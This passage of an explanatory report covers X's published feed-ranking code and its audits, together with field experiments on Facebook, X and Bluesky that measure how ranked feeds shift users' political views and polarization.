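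| Settings | The 30 ranking weights; the switches for Grok, Phoenix, evergreen sources and logging | Which behaviour X rewards, and which components run at all |

The missing models and weights matter most, because nobody can reproduce the order of a single feed without them. The missing topic codes matter less. An auditor cannot match a logged number to a category such as sport without them, but X uses those categories only for metrics. The evergreen table is an intermediate case. X selects some posts for extra routes into the candidate pool, including one that crosses national borders, and does not publish the criteria. However, those routes are off by default, and the 48-hour limit still applies to posts in the main ranking.

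### Old code that no longer runs

In March 2023 the code multiplied the scores of posts from paying accounts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. This was the most widely noticed finding from the first release, and NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics suggested that it might interest US regulators. In July 2023 the code also gave creators who were eligible to sell subscriptions a boost of 1.1 or 1.3. By September 2025 these boosts had disappeared or remained only in code that the feed does not run. The claim that X quadruples the reach of paying accounts therefore refers to the code of early 2023. Even then, the multiplier applied to a post's score and did not necessarily quadruple its viewers.

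Payment may still matter. The ranking model in the 2025 code still receives the author's verification status and may raise or lower scores because of it. A recommendation service from 2023 also puts posts by paying accounts first by default. Bekavac and Mayer found that the code for push notifications still calls this service, so payment may affect which posts X notifies people about even if it has no effect on their feeds. The European Commission's December 2025 fine over the paid checkmark did not concern ranking.

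Evidence on how accounts fared has to come from outside the code. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2026) measured visibility on Twitter before it became X and found that accounts verified under the older, free system received less exposure in the ranked feed than either paying or unverified accounts.

The old code that X left in place in 2025 is a bigger risk for auditors. When X rebuilt For You around a single pipeline, it kept three pipelines from 2023 that the new product never uses. Files in this unused code refer to 36 settings that the 2025 repository no longer defines, though the July 2023 version defines them all. They include 17 ranking weights, a rule that let posts by verified authors skip a test of social connection, and filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. Judging by the repository, those filters were not part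 of the 2025 feed, but an auditor who searched for the word "competitor" could have concluded that X was secretly hiding rivals' posts that year. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have produced such findings themselves if they had not checked which code was reachable.

Their check has a limit, which they acknowledge. It shows which code the published system would call, and X may deploy something else.

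### Auditing a superseded repository

The rewritten repository had been public for ten months when the audit came out. Bekavac and Mayer say they stayed with the old one because X's Help Center and transparency pages still refer to it and because they had begun before the new one appeared. Both reasons are fair, and the first shows that X's official explanations refer readers to code X has since replaced. But using the old code limits what the audit can show about the present. Its finding that X withholds its ranking weights was true of the code they examined but already out of date for X as a whole when they published it.

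The weights X has published at different times show how much the answer depends on the version.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 companion file | September 2025 defaults | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0 | 5 |
| Report | −369 | 0 | −234 |

The 2023 figure for replies is based on a statement, which Bekavac and Mayer quote, that a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. (The post on the site of NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics gives the figure as 27 reposts rather than 27 likes, which would double a reply's weight.) By August 2026, a reply's weight had fallen to 10 times that of a like. The two sets of weights belong to different models, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that X decided to reward conversation less. If Phoenix predicts higher reply probabilities than the 2023 model did, the lower weight could have the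 same effect on ranking as the old one.

People also immediately misread the August numbers. They divided the size of the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added an explanation to the code the next day. The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will react, not the number of people who already have. X says the average chance of a report is more than a thousand times lower than that of a like. If so, the report term on average cancels less than 468/1,000, or 47%, of what the like term adds.

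Sharing a post by copying its link has a weight of 20, which is 40 times the weight of a like. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out a reason given in the code, that rare actions need large weights to have any effect on the score. X may also value this kind of share more because it takes more effort than a like. Without the typical probability of each action, the weights do not show which behaviour X rewards most.

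Even the full formula would not determine a post's position. In August 2026 X still multiplied the scores of posts from unfollowed accounts by 0.75, the old default. It also lowered the scores of repeated posts by the same author and reordered the results so that neighbouring posts were less alike. X moved some recent posts by authors with up to 1,000 followers up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place, using settings that depended partly on the user's experiment group. It supplied synthetic data and reduced configurations for running the code elsewhere. Programmers can use these to test how the parts work together, but not to reproduce the scores that real users' posts receive.

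### Labels that may not come out the same twice

Twitter's 2023 system used trained classifiers to detect abuse. Twitter published the code for training one of them but not the trained model. A researcher with access to that model could have studied which posts it classified as abusive. In the 2025 code, some of this detection depends on Grok. When the Grok layer is on, each post in the ranking pipeline carries labels for categories such as spam, violence, "slop" and low quality. The code shows what happens to a post labelled as spam, but not what leads Grok to apply that label.

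Publishing the prompts would help, but Bekavac and Mayer argue that it would not make the labels reproducible. A language model can give different answers to the same question. X stores each post's labels, so viewers get the result of a single run, while an auditor who runs the model again may get different labels. An operator can reduce this problem by turning off random sampling and keeping the exact version of the model, but models change often, so an auditor who arrives a year later needs the stored labels as well as the prompts.

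One of Grok's labels records whether a post leans left or right. According to a comment in the code, X uses this label only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found nothing in the release that uses it to rank or filter posts. They did find code, turned off by default, that counts how many left- and right-leaning posts each viewer receives. Published code can rule out some suspicions about the system it covers, but not about services X has not released. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* similarly doubted that the January 2026 release would settle the accusation that X favours Musk's own posts, because the release left Grok's role unclear.

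In August 2026, X started testing a page called "Under the Hood", where some users can download totals for the labels that may have limited their visibility in the past month. These totals are useful to someone who suspects a hidden restriction, but a researcher would need labels for individual posts across many accounts and over a longer period.

### Four disclosures and the case for secrecy

Bekavac and Mayer ask platforms for four things:

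- **Documentation for language models.** This would cover the prompts, the training objectives and the accuracy of each type of label.
- **The settings in use.** Platforms would publish the actual weights and switches, including those for each A/B test.
- **A list of reachable code.** It would mark which parts of a release the product uses, so that auditors do not mistake leftovers for live features.
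- **Releases that keep pace with the production system.** Auditors could then match a finding to a date.

X partly met the second request by publishing working weights in the August release, but it still withheld the prompts for its content classifiers and the trained parameters of the full Phoenix model.

X's two main arguments for withholding material are that competitors could copy its ranking methods and that spammers could use the details of filters and thresholds to evade them. Bekavac and Mayer accept that any large platform will keep some things confidential for these reasons, though outsiders cannot judge whether a particular omission is justified.

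The argument about spam is strong for thresholds. If a filter removes posts above a certain spam score, a spammer who knows that score and can run the classifier will write posts that score just below it. The argument is weaker for ranking weights, which X withheld in January 2026 and published in August. In the same release, X also explained a defence against manipulation, and knowing how it works does not make it much easier to defeat. Reports affect ranking only when the post appeared in the reporting user's home feed, so a group that opens a post from a shared link and reports it together should have little effect.

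In the August code, Antipov found a label named FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY, which keeps a post out of the home feed and puts it behind a warning. Like Facebook's break-glass measures, it lets X change what people see at short notice. The code doesn't show whether X has ever applied the label. X could publish the dates on which it used the label or changed a weight without revealing any thresholds to spammers.

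## X and Facebook: comparing feed experiments across platforms and years

X's published code shows roughly how the company scores posts, but not how the resulting feed affects readers. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested the feed's effects in a 2023 experiment. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), they report that people who switched to X's ranked feed for seven weeks moved towards conservative positions.

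The 2020 Facebook experiment and Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X both found no effect on political attitudes from switching ranking off. Gauthier and colleagues did find an effect from switching ranking on, but the Facebook study did not test that change, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### The X experiment of summer 2023

In 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed, For You, and a chronological feed, Following, each in its own tab. The researchers could therefore run their experiment without X's cooperation by paying people to stay on one tab. In July, the survey company YouGov contacted 13,265 members of its US panel and kept those who used X at least several times a month. It then randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds and offered them $2.50 to use it until a second survey, on average about seven weeks later.

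In all, 4,965 people completed both surveys. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment split each group roughly in half, so about half of the participants had to switch feeds and the rest kept the one they had.

The researchers could not enforce the feed assignments, but about 85% of participants said they had kept to theirs always or most of the time. Of those who also ran a browser extension that recorded their setting, 89% were on the assigned feed. The main results compare people by the feed they were assigned, not the one they used, so they probably understate the effect a little.

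About 18% of the 6,043 people who completed the first survey did not complete the second. Dropout was almost identical for the two feeds, but people who had to change feeds were about two percentage points more likely to drop out than those who didn't. Gauthier and colleagues calculated how far uneven dropout could have distorted their results and concluded that it does not explain them.

### Switching ranking on and switching it off

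The table shows how the four groups compared at the end. The last row covers only the 2,387 people who let the researchers look up whom they followed.

| | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 626 | 580 | 1,918 | 1,841 |
| Republican issues among policy priorities (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
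| Consider the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Follow any conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to ranking gave 4.7 percentage points more of their priorities to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime than those who stayed. This is a difference in average scores, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. An index of all the questions on policy and current events moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a plausible range of 0.04 to 0.21. That would move someone from the middle of the range past about 5% of the other participants. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely moved, but the sample is too small to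 test this reliably.

Partisanship and affective polarization did not change in either direction. People who switched to the ranked feed did not become more likely to call themselves Republicans or more hostile to the other party.

Switching ranking off changed the index by only 0.017 standard deviations, also in the conservative direction. If leaving the ranked feed had undone its effect, the index should have fallen by about 0.12. The published figures imply a plausible range of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a fall of that size. This half of the experiment had three times as many participants as the other, so a lack of data does not explain the null result.

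The Facebook comparison depends on this difference. Suppose Gauthier and colleagues had ignored people's starting feeds and simply compared everyone assigned to ranking with everyone assigned to chronological order. The effect of ranking would have been roughly

(0.24 × 0.12) − (0.76 × 0.017) = 0.016

standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero. (The second term is negative because people who left the ranked feed became very slightly more conservative than those who stayed.) The same data would then have supported the headline that X's algorithm has no political effect.

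### The accounts people began to follow

To explain the difference, the researchers used a browser extension to save the first 100 posts a participant would see under each setting, then labelled them with a language model, Llama 3. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% of the chronological feed to 17.1% of the ranked one, while liberal posts rose from 32.0% to 33.0%. The ranked feed therefore favoured conservatives only relative to chronological order, and still showed almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones. Posts from news outlets fell the most, from 26.7% to 11.3%, while those from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%.

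The ranked feed shows posts from accounts the user does not follow, and some people who switched to it began following conservative activists they found there. They did not increase the number of liberal accounts they followed. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds they would have seen if they had switched back contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

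On this account, people who had long used the ranked feed followed such accounts before the experiment began, and kept seeing them after the researchers moved them to the chronological feed. The first table fits this explanation, since people who switched to ranking ended up with views much like those of its long-standing users. Gauthier and colleagues add that it could explain why paying people to leave Facebook altogether has had some political effects in other experiments, because people who leave also stop seeing the accounts they follow.

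The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test all of it, because nobody in the study switched ranking on and then off again. Yet Timothy Graham, a communication researcher at Queensland University of Technology, wrote that new following patterns endured "even after switching back to the chronological feed". Nature Asia likewise stated in a press release that the effects endure once algorithmic curation ends. The researchers inferred this because people who switched to ranking followed new accounts, while a separate group who switched away from it did not drop old ones. They did not measure whether anyone's opinions lasted after a return to chronological order.

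The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), an announcement by one researcher's employer, calls the asymmetry "very surprising at first". This suggests the explanation came after the result, which is a reason to run a second experiment.

Switching to ranking was also probably not people's first exposure to it, though the paper describes "initial exposure". Twitter had ranked its main feed since 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) reports that in 2020 the mobile apps let people choose to see the latest tweets first but returned them to ranking after a period of inactivity. People on other devices had no choice. Most long-standing users who preferred the chronological feed in 2023 had therefore probably seen a ranked one before. Either the 2023 ranking affected them differently from earlier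 versions, or the earlier effects had faded, which would be hard to reconcile with a theory of lasting effects.

People who choose the chronological feed may also respond differently to ranking. In this sample they were slightly older, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more interested in news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

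### What separates X from Facebook

The two experiments differed in more than the direction of the switch.

| | Facebook | X |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Meta | Elon Musk |
| Period | September to December 2020 | July to September 2023 |
| Election | A presidential election during the experiment | The next presidential election more than a year away |
| Switch tested | Ranking off | Ranking on and ranking off |
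| How people changed feed | Meta changed it for them | They chose the tab themselves, for payment |
| Main political outcomes | Issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge | Policy priorities, views on Trump and Ukraine, partisanship, affective polarization |
| Chronological feed | Friends, groups and pages, the same sources as the ranked feed | Followed accounts only, while the ranked feed added others |

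The X experiment isolates the direction of the switch between feeds better than it isolates any other difference from the Facebook experiments. It tested both directions on one platform, in the same weeks and with the same questions, so neither the platform's owner nor the year can explain why only one direction had an effect. The main alternative explanation is that different kinds of people had chosen each feed before the experiment.

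On X, affective polarization didn't change even when policy views did, so a Facebook experiment that switched ranking on might have found no effect on it either. A measure of issue polarization could also miss a shift like the one on X, because it tracks the gap between the parties. If Democrats score 2 on a ten-point scale and Republicans score 8, and both move half a point to the right, everyone's views have changed but the gap is still 6. Facebook's null result on issue polarization therefore doesn't rule out that both parties' views moved in the same direction.

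Facebook's ranked feed drew on sources the user had already chosen, so it offered fewer new accounts to follow than X's did, although reshares could still introduce some. If new follows caused the shift on X, switching ranking on at Facebook should have had a weaker effect, but neither study tested that prediction.

The platform, its owner, the year and the nearness of an election all changed together, so the evidence can't separate their effects. Facebook's emergency "break-glass" measures were another difference. An experiment on Facebook in 2023, or on Twitter before Musk bought it, would have helped to separate these effects.

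Musk's ownership is an obvious possible explanation, and Gauthier and colleagues write that the effects depend on the owner's preferences, but they did not compare owners. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, offers a different explanation in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). He thinks the ranked feed promotes whatever attracts engagement, which in this setting happened to be more conservative content. Either explanation could account for the feed that the researchers recorded. Quattrociocchi considers the X and Facebook results complementary.

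### Other studies of the same feed

Studies of Twitter from before the sale might seem to settle whether Musk's ownership mattered. The best known is the work of Huszár and colleagues, most of whom were Twitter employees. When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it randomly chose 1% of users who would never receive it in their main feed. The researchers compared this group with a sample of other users, who had the ranked feed. For a set of tweets, they calculated

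amplification = (share of ranked group reached ÷ share of chronological group reached) − 1

If a party's tweets reached 20% of the ranked group and 10% of the chronological group, amplification was 100%. In six of seven countries, ranking amplified the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Germany, the seventh country, the difference was not significant.

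However, the researchers found no link between party and amplification when they looked at individual politicians. Both results can be true because the party figure counts each reader only once. Suppose a party has two politicians who each reach ten different people without ranking and twenty people with it. The party's total audience stays at twenty if ranking shows both politicians to the same people, but doubles to forty if it shows them to different people. Whether Twitter's ranking favoured the right in 2020 therefore depends partly on whether one measures each politician's audience or the party's combined audience.

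This evidence is easy to misdate because the experiment began in 2016, the measurements of politicians' tweets come from 1 April to 15 August 2020, and the journal version appeared in 2022. Gauthier and colleagues describe it as a study of the feed when Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, while Graham calls it "a study in 2022". Huszár and colleagues warn that the ranking changed over the years, partly because Twitter used differences between the two groups to improve it.

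Twitter users who had never used the ranked feed would also have been excellent participants for an experiment that switched ranking on, although algorithms still recommended accounts to them and personalised their search results.

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Smitha Milli's team studied Twitter's feed from 11 to 27 February 2023, four months after the sale. The team collected the first ten tweets from the ranked feeds of 806 people, along with the ten latest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants rated the tweets without knowing which feed they came from. The ranked tweets were more partisan, and 62% of the political ones expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological feed. The ranked tweets also made readers feel worse about the other political side, although the study measured reactions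 to individual tweets, not lasting changes in attitude.

Those two weeks may have been unusual. The technology newsletter Platformer alleged at the time that Twitter had changed its code to boost Musk's tweets, which he denied. Musk appeared 1,387 times in participants' ranked feeds and 151 times in their chronological ones. Across the 1,730 times participants completed the study, he wrote about 8% of the tweets at the top of their ranked feeds, and no other account appeared nearly as often. Milli and colleagues think he received an abnormal amount of amplification, but they can't tell from their data whether the alleged change caused it.

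They also anticipated the mechanism later proposed in the summer experiment. People tend to follow accounts that a ranked feed has shown them, so over time ranking shapes the chronological feed too. Comparing the two feeds can therefore miss some of ranking's effect.

For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), Ye, Luceri and Ferrara used 120 automated accounts, known as sock puppets, to collect 9.79 million tweets from 2 October to 19 November 2024, before and after the US presidential election. They examined only posts from accounts that the sock puppets did not follow. A chronological feed doesn't contain such posts, so they used politically balanced sock puppets as the comparison.

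Left- and right-leaning accounts mostly received recommendations from their own side. Thirty accounts that followed nobody saw more right-leaning than left-leaning content. Among the 20 authors these accounts saw most, right-leaning authors received 30% of the exposure and left-leaning authors 13%, with posts near the top of the feed given more weight. Some earlier studies had found that ranking pushed people towards the centre, so Ye and colleagues suggest that X may have moved away from promoting moderate content. But most of those studies looked at the whole feed, so the difference in method could also explain the different results.

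The four studies are in order of date, but they do not form a time series.

| Study | Data from | Comparison | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huszár and colleagues | April to August 2020 | Users who never had ranking | People reached by politicians and news links |
| Milli and colleagues | February 2023 | Latest tweets from followed accounts | Users' ratings of ten tweets per feed |
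| Gauthier and colleagues | July to September 2023 | X's Following tab | Survey answers, follows and 100 posts per feed |
| Ye and colleagues | October to November 2024 | Politically balanced sock puppets | Exposure to accounts the sock puppets did not follow |

The two studies from 2023 are the most alike, but even they are hard to compare. In February, right-leaning tweets made up 16% of political tweets in the chronological feed and 23% in the ranked one, a difference of about seven points. In the summer experiment, the difference for conservative posts was 2.5 points. These figures alone don't show that X more than halved the tilt in five months.

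But about 77% of the February participants leaned left, and ranking changed left-leaning users' feeds the most. In their feeds, the right-leaning share of political tweets rose from 8% to 16%. In Democrats' feeds in the summer, the conservative share rose from 5.4% to 9.3%. Those increases are quite close in relative terms, so differences in who took part may explain much of the apparent change in X's feed. The studies also used different labels and recorded different numbers of posts, and Musk's unusual prominence may have raised the February figures.

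X may have changed its ranking again between the summer of 2023 and the 2024 audit. Graham and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts rose by 138% after he endorsed Trump on 13 July 2024, and that right-leaning accounts gained visibility over progressive ones. Trump also survived an assassination attempt that day, which would have changed what people wanted to read. The figures are compatible with a change to the algorithm, but the news could have produced at least part of the rise.

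Researchers cannot easily extend any of these series. Milli and colleagues used Twitter's data-access system to collect their chronological feeds, and Efstratiou and colleagues note that the platform no longer offers the access that made many such studies possible.

### A feed from 2023 in a journal from 2026

Gauthier and colleagues finished their fieldwork in September 2023. *Nature* received the paper in December 2024 and published it on 18 February 2026, 29 months after the fieldwork ended. X had released the code for its new Grok-based ranking four weeks before publication.

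The experiment therefore measured a system that X had since rebuilt, but most announcements of it use the present tense. Science Media Centre Spain's title reads like a finding about X in 2026. The University of St.Gallen writes that X's algorithms "can shift" opinion in a pro-Republican direction, although the experiment found no effect on partisanship. In *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?*, an article for Bocconi University, Costa is more careful about context and notes that X was already highly politicized in 2023.

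The researchers say the effects they found are specific to the platform and the period. They warn that the effects may be smaller for people who rarely use X, and that an algorithm that amplifies both political sides might not have the same result. They also acknowledge that platforms can change their algorithms during a study without telling anyone. If X did so that summer, the results are an average across several versions of the feed. Their conclusion is broader than these limits but still cautious, stating only that feed algorithms "can" play an important role in shaping political opinions.

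The outside experts who spoke to Science Media Centre Spain generally praised the design but questioned how widely the findings apply. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, said that X's algorithm changes constantly and that the results could differ today. Ramón Salaverría, a journalism professor at the University of Navarra, called a similar effect in other countries "only a hypothesis" and pointed out that seven weeks cannot show the effect of years on the platform. The idea that early exposure has lasting effects most needs another experiment, and Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, thought it was probably the study's most important contribution.

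Some of what people saw in 2023 may have depended on ranking features that X later removed, such as the boost for paying accounts. Ye and colleagues suggest that this boost may have helped political commentators and influencers. If conservative activists were more likely to pay, the boost would have contributed to the conservative tilt, but the experiment did not vary the boost and so could not measure its contribution.

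The mechanism may carry over to the rebuilt feed better than the political direction does. X's new system still recommends accounts that people don't follow, so it can still change whom they follow. But the 2023 data don't show whether those accounts lean right now, because that depends on which posts the current model promotes and who writes them.

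## Experiments in which researchers do the ranking

The experiments on Facebook and X compared feeds that the companies had built and could change at any time. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by writing the ranking rule themselves. They then know exactly what the treatment was, and another team can apply the same rule later. Researchers can do their own ranking without a platform's cooperation. A browser extension can reorder the feed a platform sends to someone's computer, and on Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles X, anyone can build a feed for other people to use.

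### How a browser extension reorders a feed

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) explain the extension method in *Reranking Social Media Feeds*, a practical guide that comes with working code. On X, it works like this:

1. The user opens X in a desktop browser. The page asks X's servers for posts, and X's recommender replies with a batch.
2. The extension intercepts the batch before the page displays it and sends the posts to the researchers' server.
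3. The server scores each post. It can simply look for keywords, but recent experiments use language models.
4. The server sorts the posts by score. It can also remove posts or add new ones.
5. The extension passes the new list to the page, which displays it like any other feed. The extension then records what the user saw and did, and sometimes inserts a survey question between posts.

For the control group, the posts make the same round trip but keep their order, so both groups wait equally long. The wait is one to three seconds in the experiments described here, which makes even the control group's feed a little slower than the ordinary one.

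Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested several scoring rules in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. One of them is

score = bridging − ½ × persuasion − ½ × toxicity

The values come from Perspective, a Google service that estimates qualities of a text. "Bridging" averages constructive qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and "toxicity" covers insults and attacks on identity. "Persuasion" apparently covers moral outrage and scapegoating. The table applies the rule to an invented batch of four items.

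| Position in X's order | Bridging | Persuasion | Toxicity | Score | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.20 | 4 |
| 2 (advertisement) | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 3 |

Advertisements and posts without text stay where they are. In the real experiment, the ranking rule moved posts by an average of about 30% of the batch's length, or 15 places in a batch of 50.

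### Hostile posts on X in the summer of 2024

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used an extension on X to test whether hostile political posts make people dislike the other party more. *Science* published the paper under another title in 2025. A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, such as support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other party. The team counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four.

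The team recruited American Democrats and Republicans between 7 July and 14 August 2024, and 1,256 people finished the study. It lasted ten days for each person, and the extension left every feed unchanged for the first three. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen group. In a parallel experiment, it took hostile posts from other participants' feeds and inserted those that agreed with the user's politics. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds kept X's ordinary order.

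| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People, including the control group | 727 | 529 |
| Posts moved per treated user per day | 85.4 down | 10.9 up |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment (0–100 scale) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Plausible range | 0.15 to 4.06 | −4.79 to −0.17 |
| Warmth when asked in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |

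The team equates a change of about two points with three years of growth in Americans' dislike of the other party. That is a large change for one week, but the confidence intervals barely exclude zero, and the team did not check whether the change lasted beyond the following day. Participants' anger and sadness also shifted while they were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. The treatments had no measurable effect on how much people used X.

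The two effects are almost the same size, although the treatments differed in size. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of what people saw before the experiment, so one treatment removed nearly ten posts in every hundred, while the other added only two or three. Each added post may have had a larger effect because it took the user's side, or the estimates may be too imprecise to compare in this way.

The extension worked only in the desktop versions of Chrome and Edge, and the team told participants to use X only through the web, although most people use social media on their phones. The team also turned away people whose feeds contained less than 5% political content, about a quarter of those it screened. The results therefore describe people who see at least that much political content and are willing to use X on a computer for ten days.

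### Five rules on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was larger and longer. Stray and colleagues held a competition for ranking rules that might reduce political hostility, chose three entries and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied these rules to Facebook, Reddit and X. The sample was 9,386 Americans, including a control group that kept the platforms' ordinary ranking.

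| Rule | What it did | Effect on affective polarization (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved constructive posts and comments up | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved toxic ones down | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | Not significant |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | Not significant |
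| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets | −0.044 |
| All five together | | −0.027 |

The combined result passes the usual 5% threshold, but polarization was one of ten primary outcomes, so the risk of a chance finding is higher than 5%. In its favour, the estimates for all five rules are in the same direction. The rules had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for political violence, and Add News did not improve news knowledge either. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

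Stray and colleagues also express the combined effect as 1.5 points on the 100-point scale and call it similar to the 2.1 points that Piccardi's team found. But Piccardi's team measured a rise in warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues measured a fall in the gap between people's feelings about the two parties. Part of that fall came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, so the effect on feelings about the other party was smaller than 1.5 points.

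Recruiting and keeping participants was hard. The team contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey. Survey dropout was similar across the groups, so it probably did not bias the comparison. The experiment again could not cover phones. The team accepted people who did as little as 30% of their social media use on a computer, so some participants may have spent most of their time on feeds outside the experiment. Stray and colleagues reasonably conclude that the same rules would have a larger effect if they also covered phones.

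The researchers' own rankers also changed during the study. Diverse Approval started on X and Reddit on 5 October but did not reach Facebook until 21 October. Until that day, a bug also kept it from working on twitter.com, though it worked on x.com. The team raised the ranker's minimum share of political posts from 15% to 20% on 12 October and lowered it again nine days later. After the election, the team cut the maximum age of inserted posts from five days to one. In January, part of the software behind Challenging Stereotypes failed for about two weeks, so the ranker served old posts during most of the final survey.

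Like the 2020 Facebook experiment, an experiment of this kind tests an average of several versions. But Stray and colleagues published the dates of their changes, so anyone who suspects that the January fault affected the results knows which days to check.

### What the platform still controls

An extension receives only the posts the platform has already selected. Stray's team worked with roughly the first 30 to 100 items, depending on the platform and the type of content. If X's recommender selected those items because they attract engagement, the extension has only engaging posts to reorder.

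Any change in how X selects posts therefore affects the treated and control groups alike, so the comparison between them keeps its internal validity. But the change can weaken or strengthen the effect of the same rule. Piccardi's rule cut exposure to hostile posts by 91.2%. Hostile posts made up 10.6% of the feed, so this was a reduction of about 9.7 posts in every hundred. If X had already halved their share to 5.3%, the same rule would have removed only 4.8. A second team could run the published code, find half the effect and wrongly conclude that the first result was a fluke.

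X's feed may well have changed during that experiment. The jump in views of Elon Musk's posts on 13 July 2024 came six days after Piccardi's team began recruiting. Whatever caused the jump, the team probably reordered a different feed from the one it had used for pilot tests.

The platform can also react to the treatment. When an extension moves hostile posts out of sight, the user stops liking them, and X's models learn from that change. X may then send the user fewer hostile posts, so that after some months the treated and control groups no longer receive comparable batches of posts. An extension experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the ranking rule and the platform's response. This matters more over the six months of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge than over one week.

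Adding posts from outside the batch makes researchers less dependent on the platform's selection, but they must then find those posts themselves. For Challenging Stereotypes, the team drew on 139 Facebook pages and groups, 413 X accounts and 95 Reddit communities, so a replication would depend on what those sources were posting at the time. It would also need the same classifiers. Stray and colleagues published the full prompt for this rule, but they ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and a later model could score the same posts differently.

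### Building the whole feed on Bluesky

Bluesky gives researchers control over the earlier stages as well. It publishes every public post in a real-time stream called the firehose and lets anyone host a custom feed that others can subscribe to. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (2026) analysed 88,302 active custom feeds and found that many run without their creators or readers actively participating. Researchers can also use custom feeds to collect data. *Paper Skygest* (2026) describes a feed of academic work whose operators know the position of every post they serve. Posts near the top received likes and reposts at a much higher rate.

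Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) used custom feeds for a large experiment, *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, which appeared in *Nature*. They recruited 2,000 American Bluesky users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

- **Chronological.** This feed was the control condition.
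- **Engagement-based.** The system took the posts that had attracted the most engagement over the past day and week, then looked for those most similar to posts the user had liked before.
- **Diversified extremity.** This feed started from the engagement-based ranking. Among political posts, it then pushed down toxic ones and those by people who posted more than five times a day, and pushed up constructive ones.

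In the study plan, the team called the third feed "representative", but they renamed it after referees objected that it did not show a representative sample of posts.

The pilot version of the third feed shows how precisely researchers can specify a treatment. If T is the probability that a post is toxic and C the probability that it is constructive, then

score = ln(likes) × (0.965T + 1.02C) ÷ (T + C)

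The ranking multiplies the score of a clearly toxic post by 0.965 and that of a clearly constructive one by 1.02. A toxic post with 1,000 likes therefore ranks level with a constructive post that has about 690. This adjustment is fairly gentle, and popular toxic posts can still rank high. The full experiment added the penalty for frequent posters.

### One rule, two different effects

The engagement-based feed contained more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) puts the increase at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026), from the university's business school, reports a 57.3% increase for political posts alone after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% probably refers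 to moral outrage.

The researchers kept the same ranking rule after election day, but the posts changed, and the rule then amplified outrage about twice as much as before. Some effects reversed. Before the election, for example, the diversified feed showed fewer posts with positive emotion than the engagement-based feed did, but afterwards it showed more. Brady and colleagues suggest that messages of solidarity and reassurance came from many different accounts after the vote, which the diversified feed was better at finding, but they did not test this explanation. A ranking rule's effect also depends on the inventory of posts, so it can change even when the rule stays the same.

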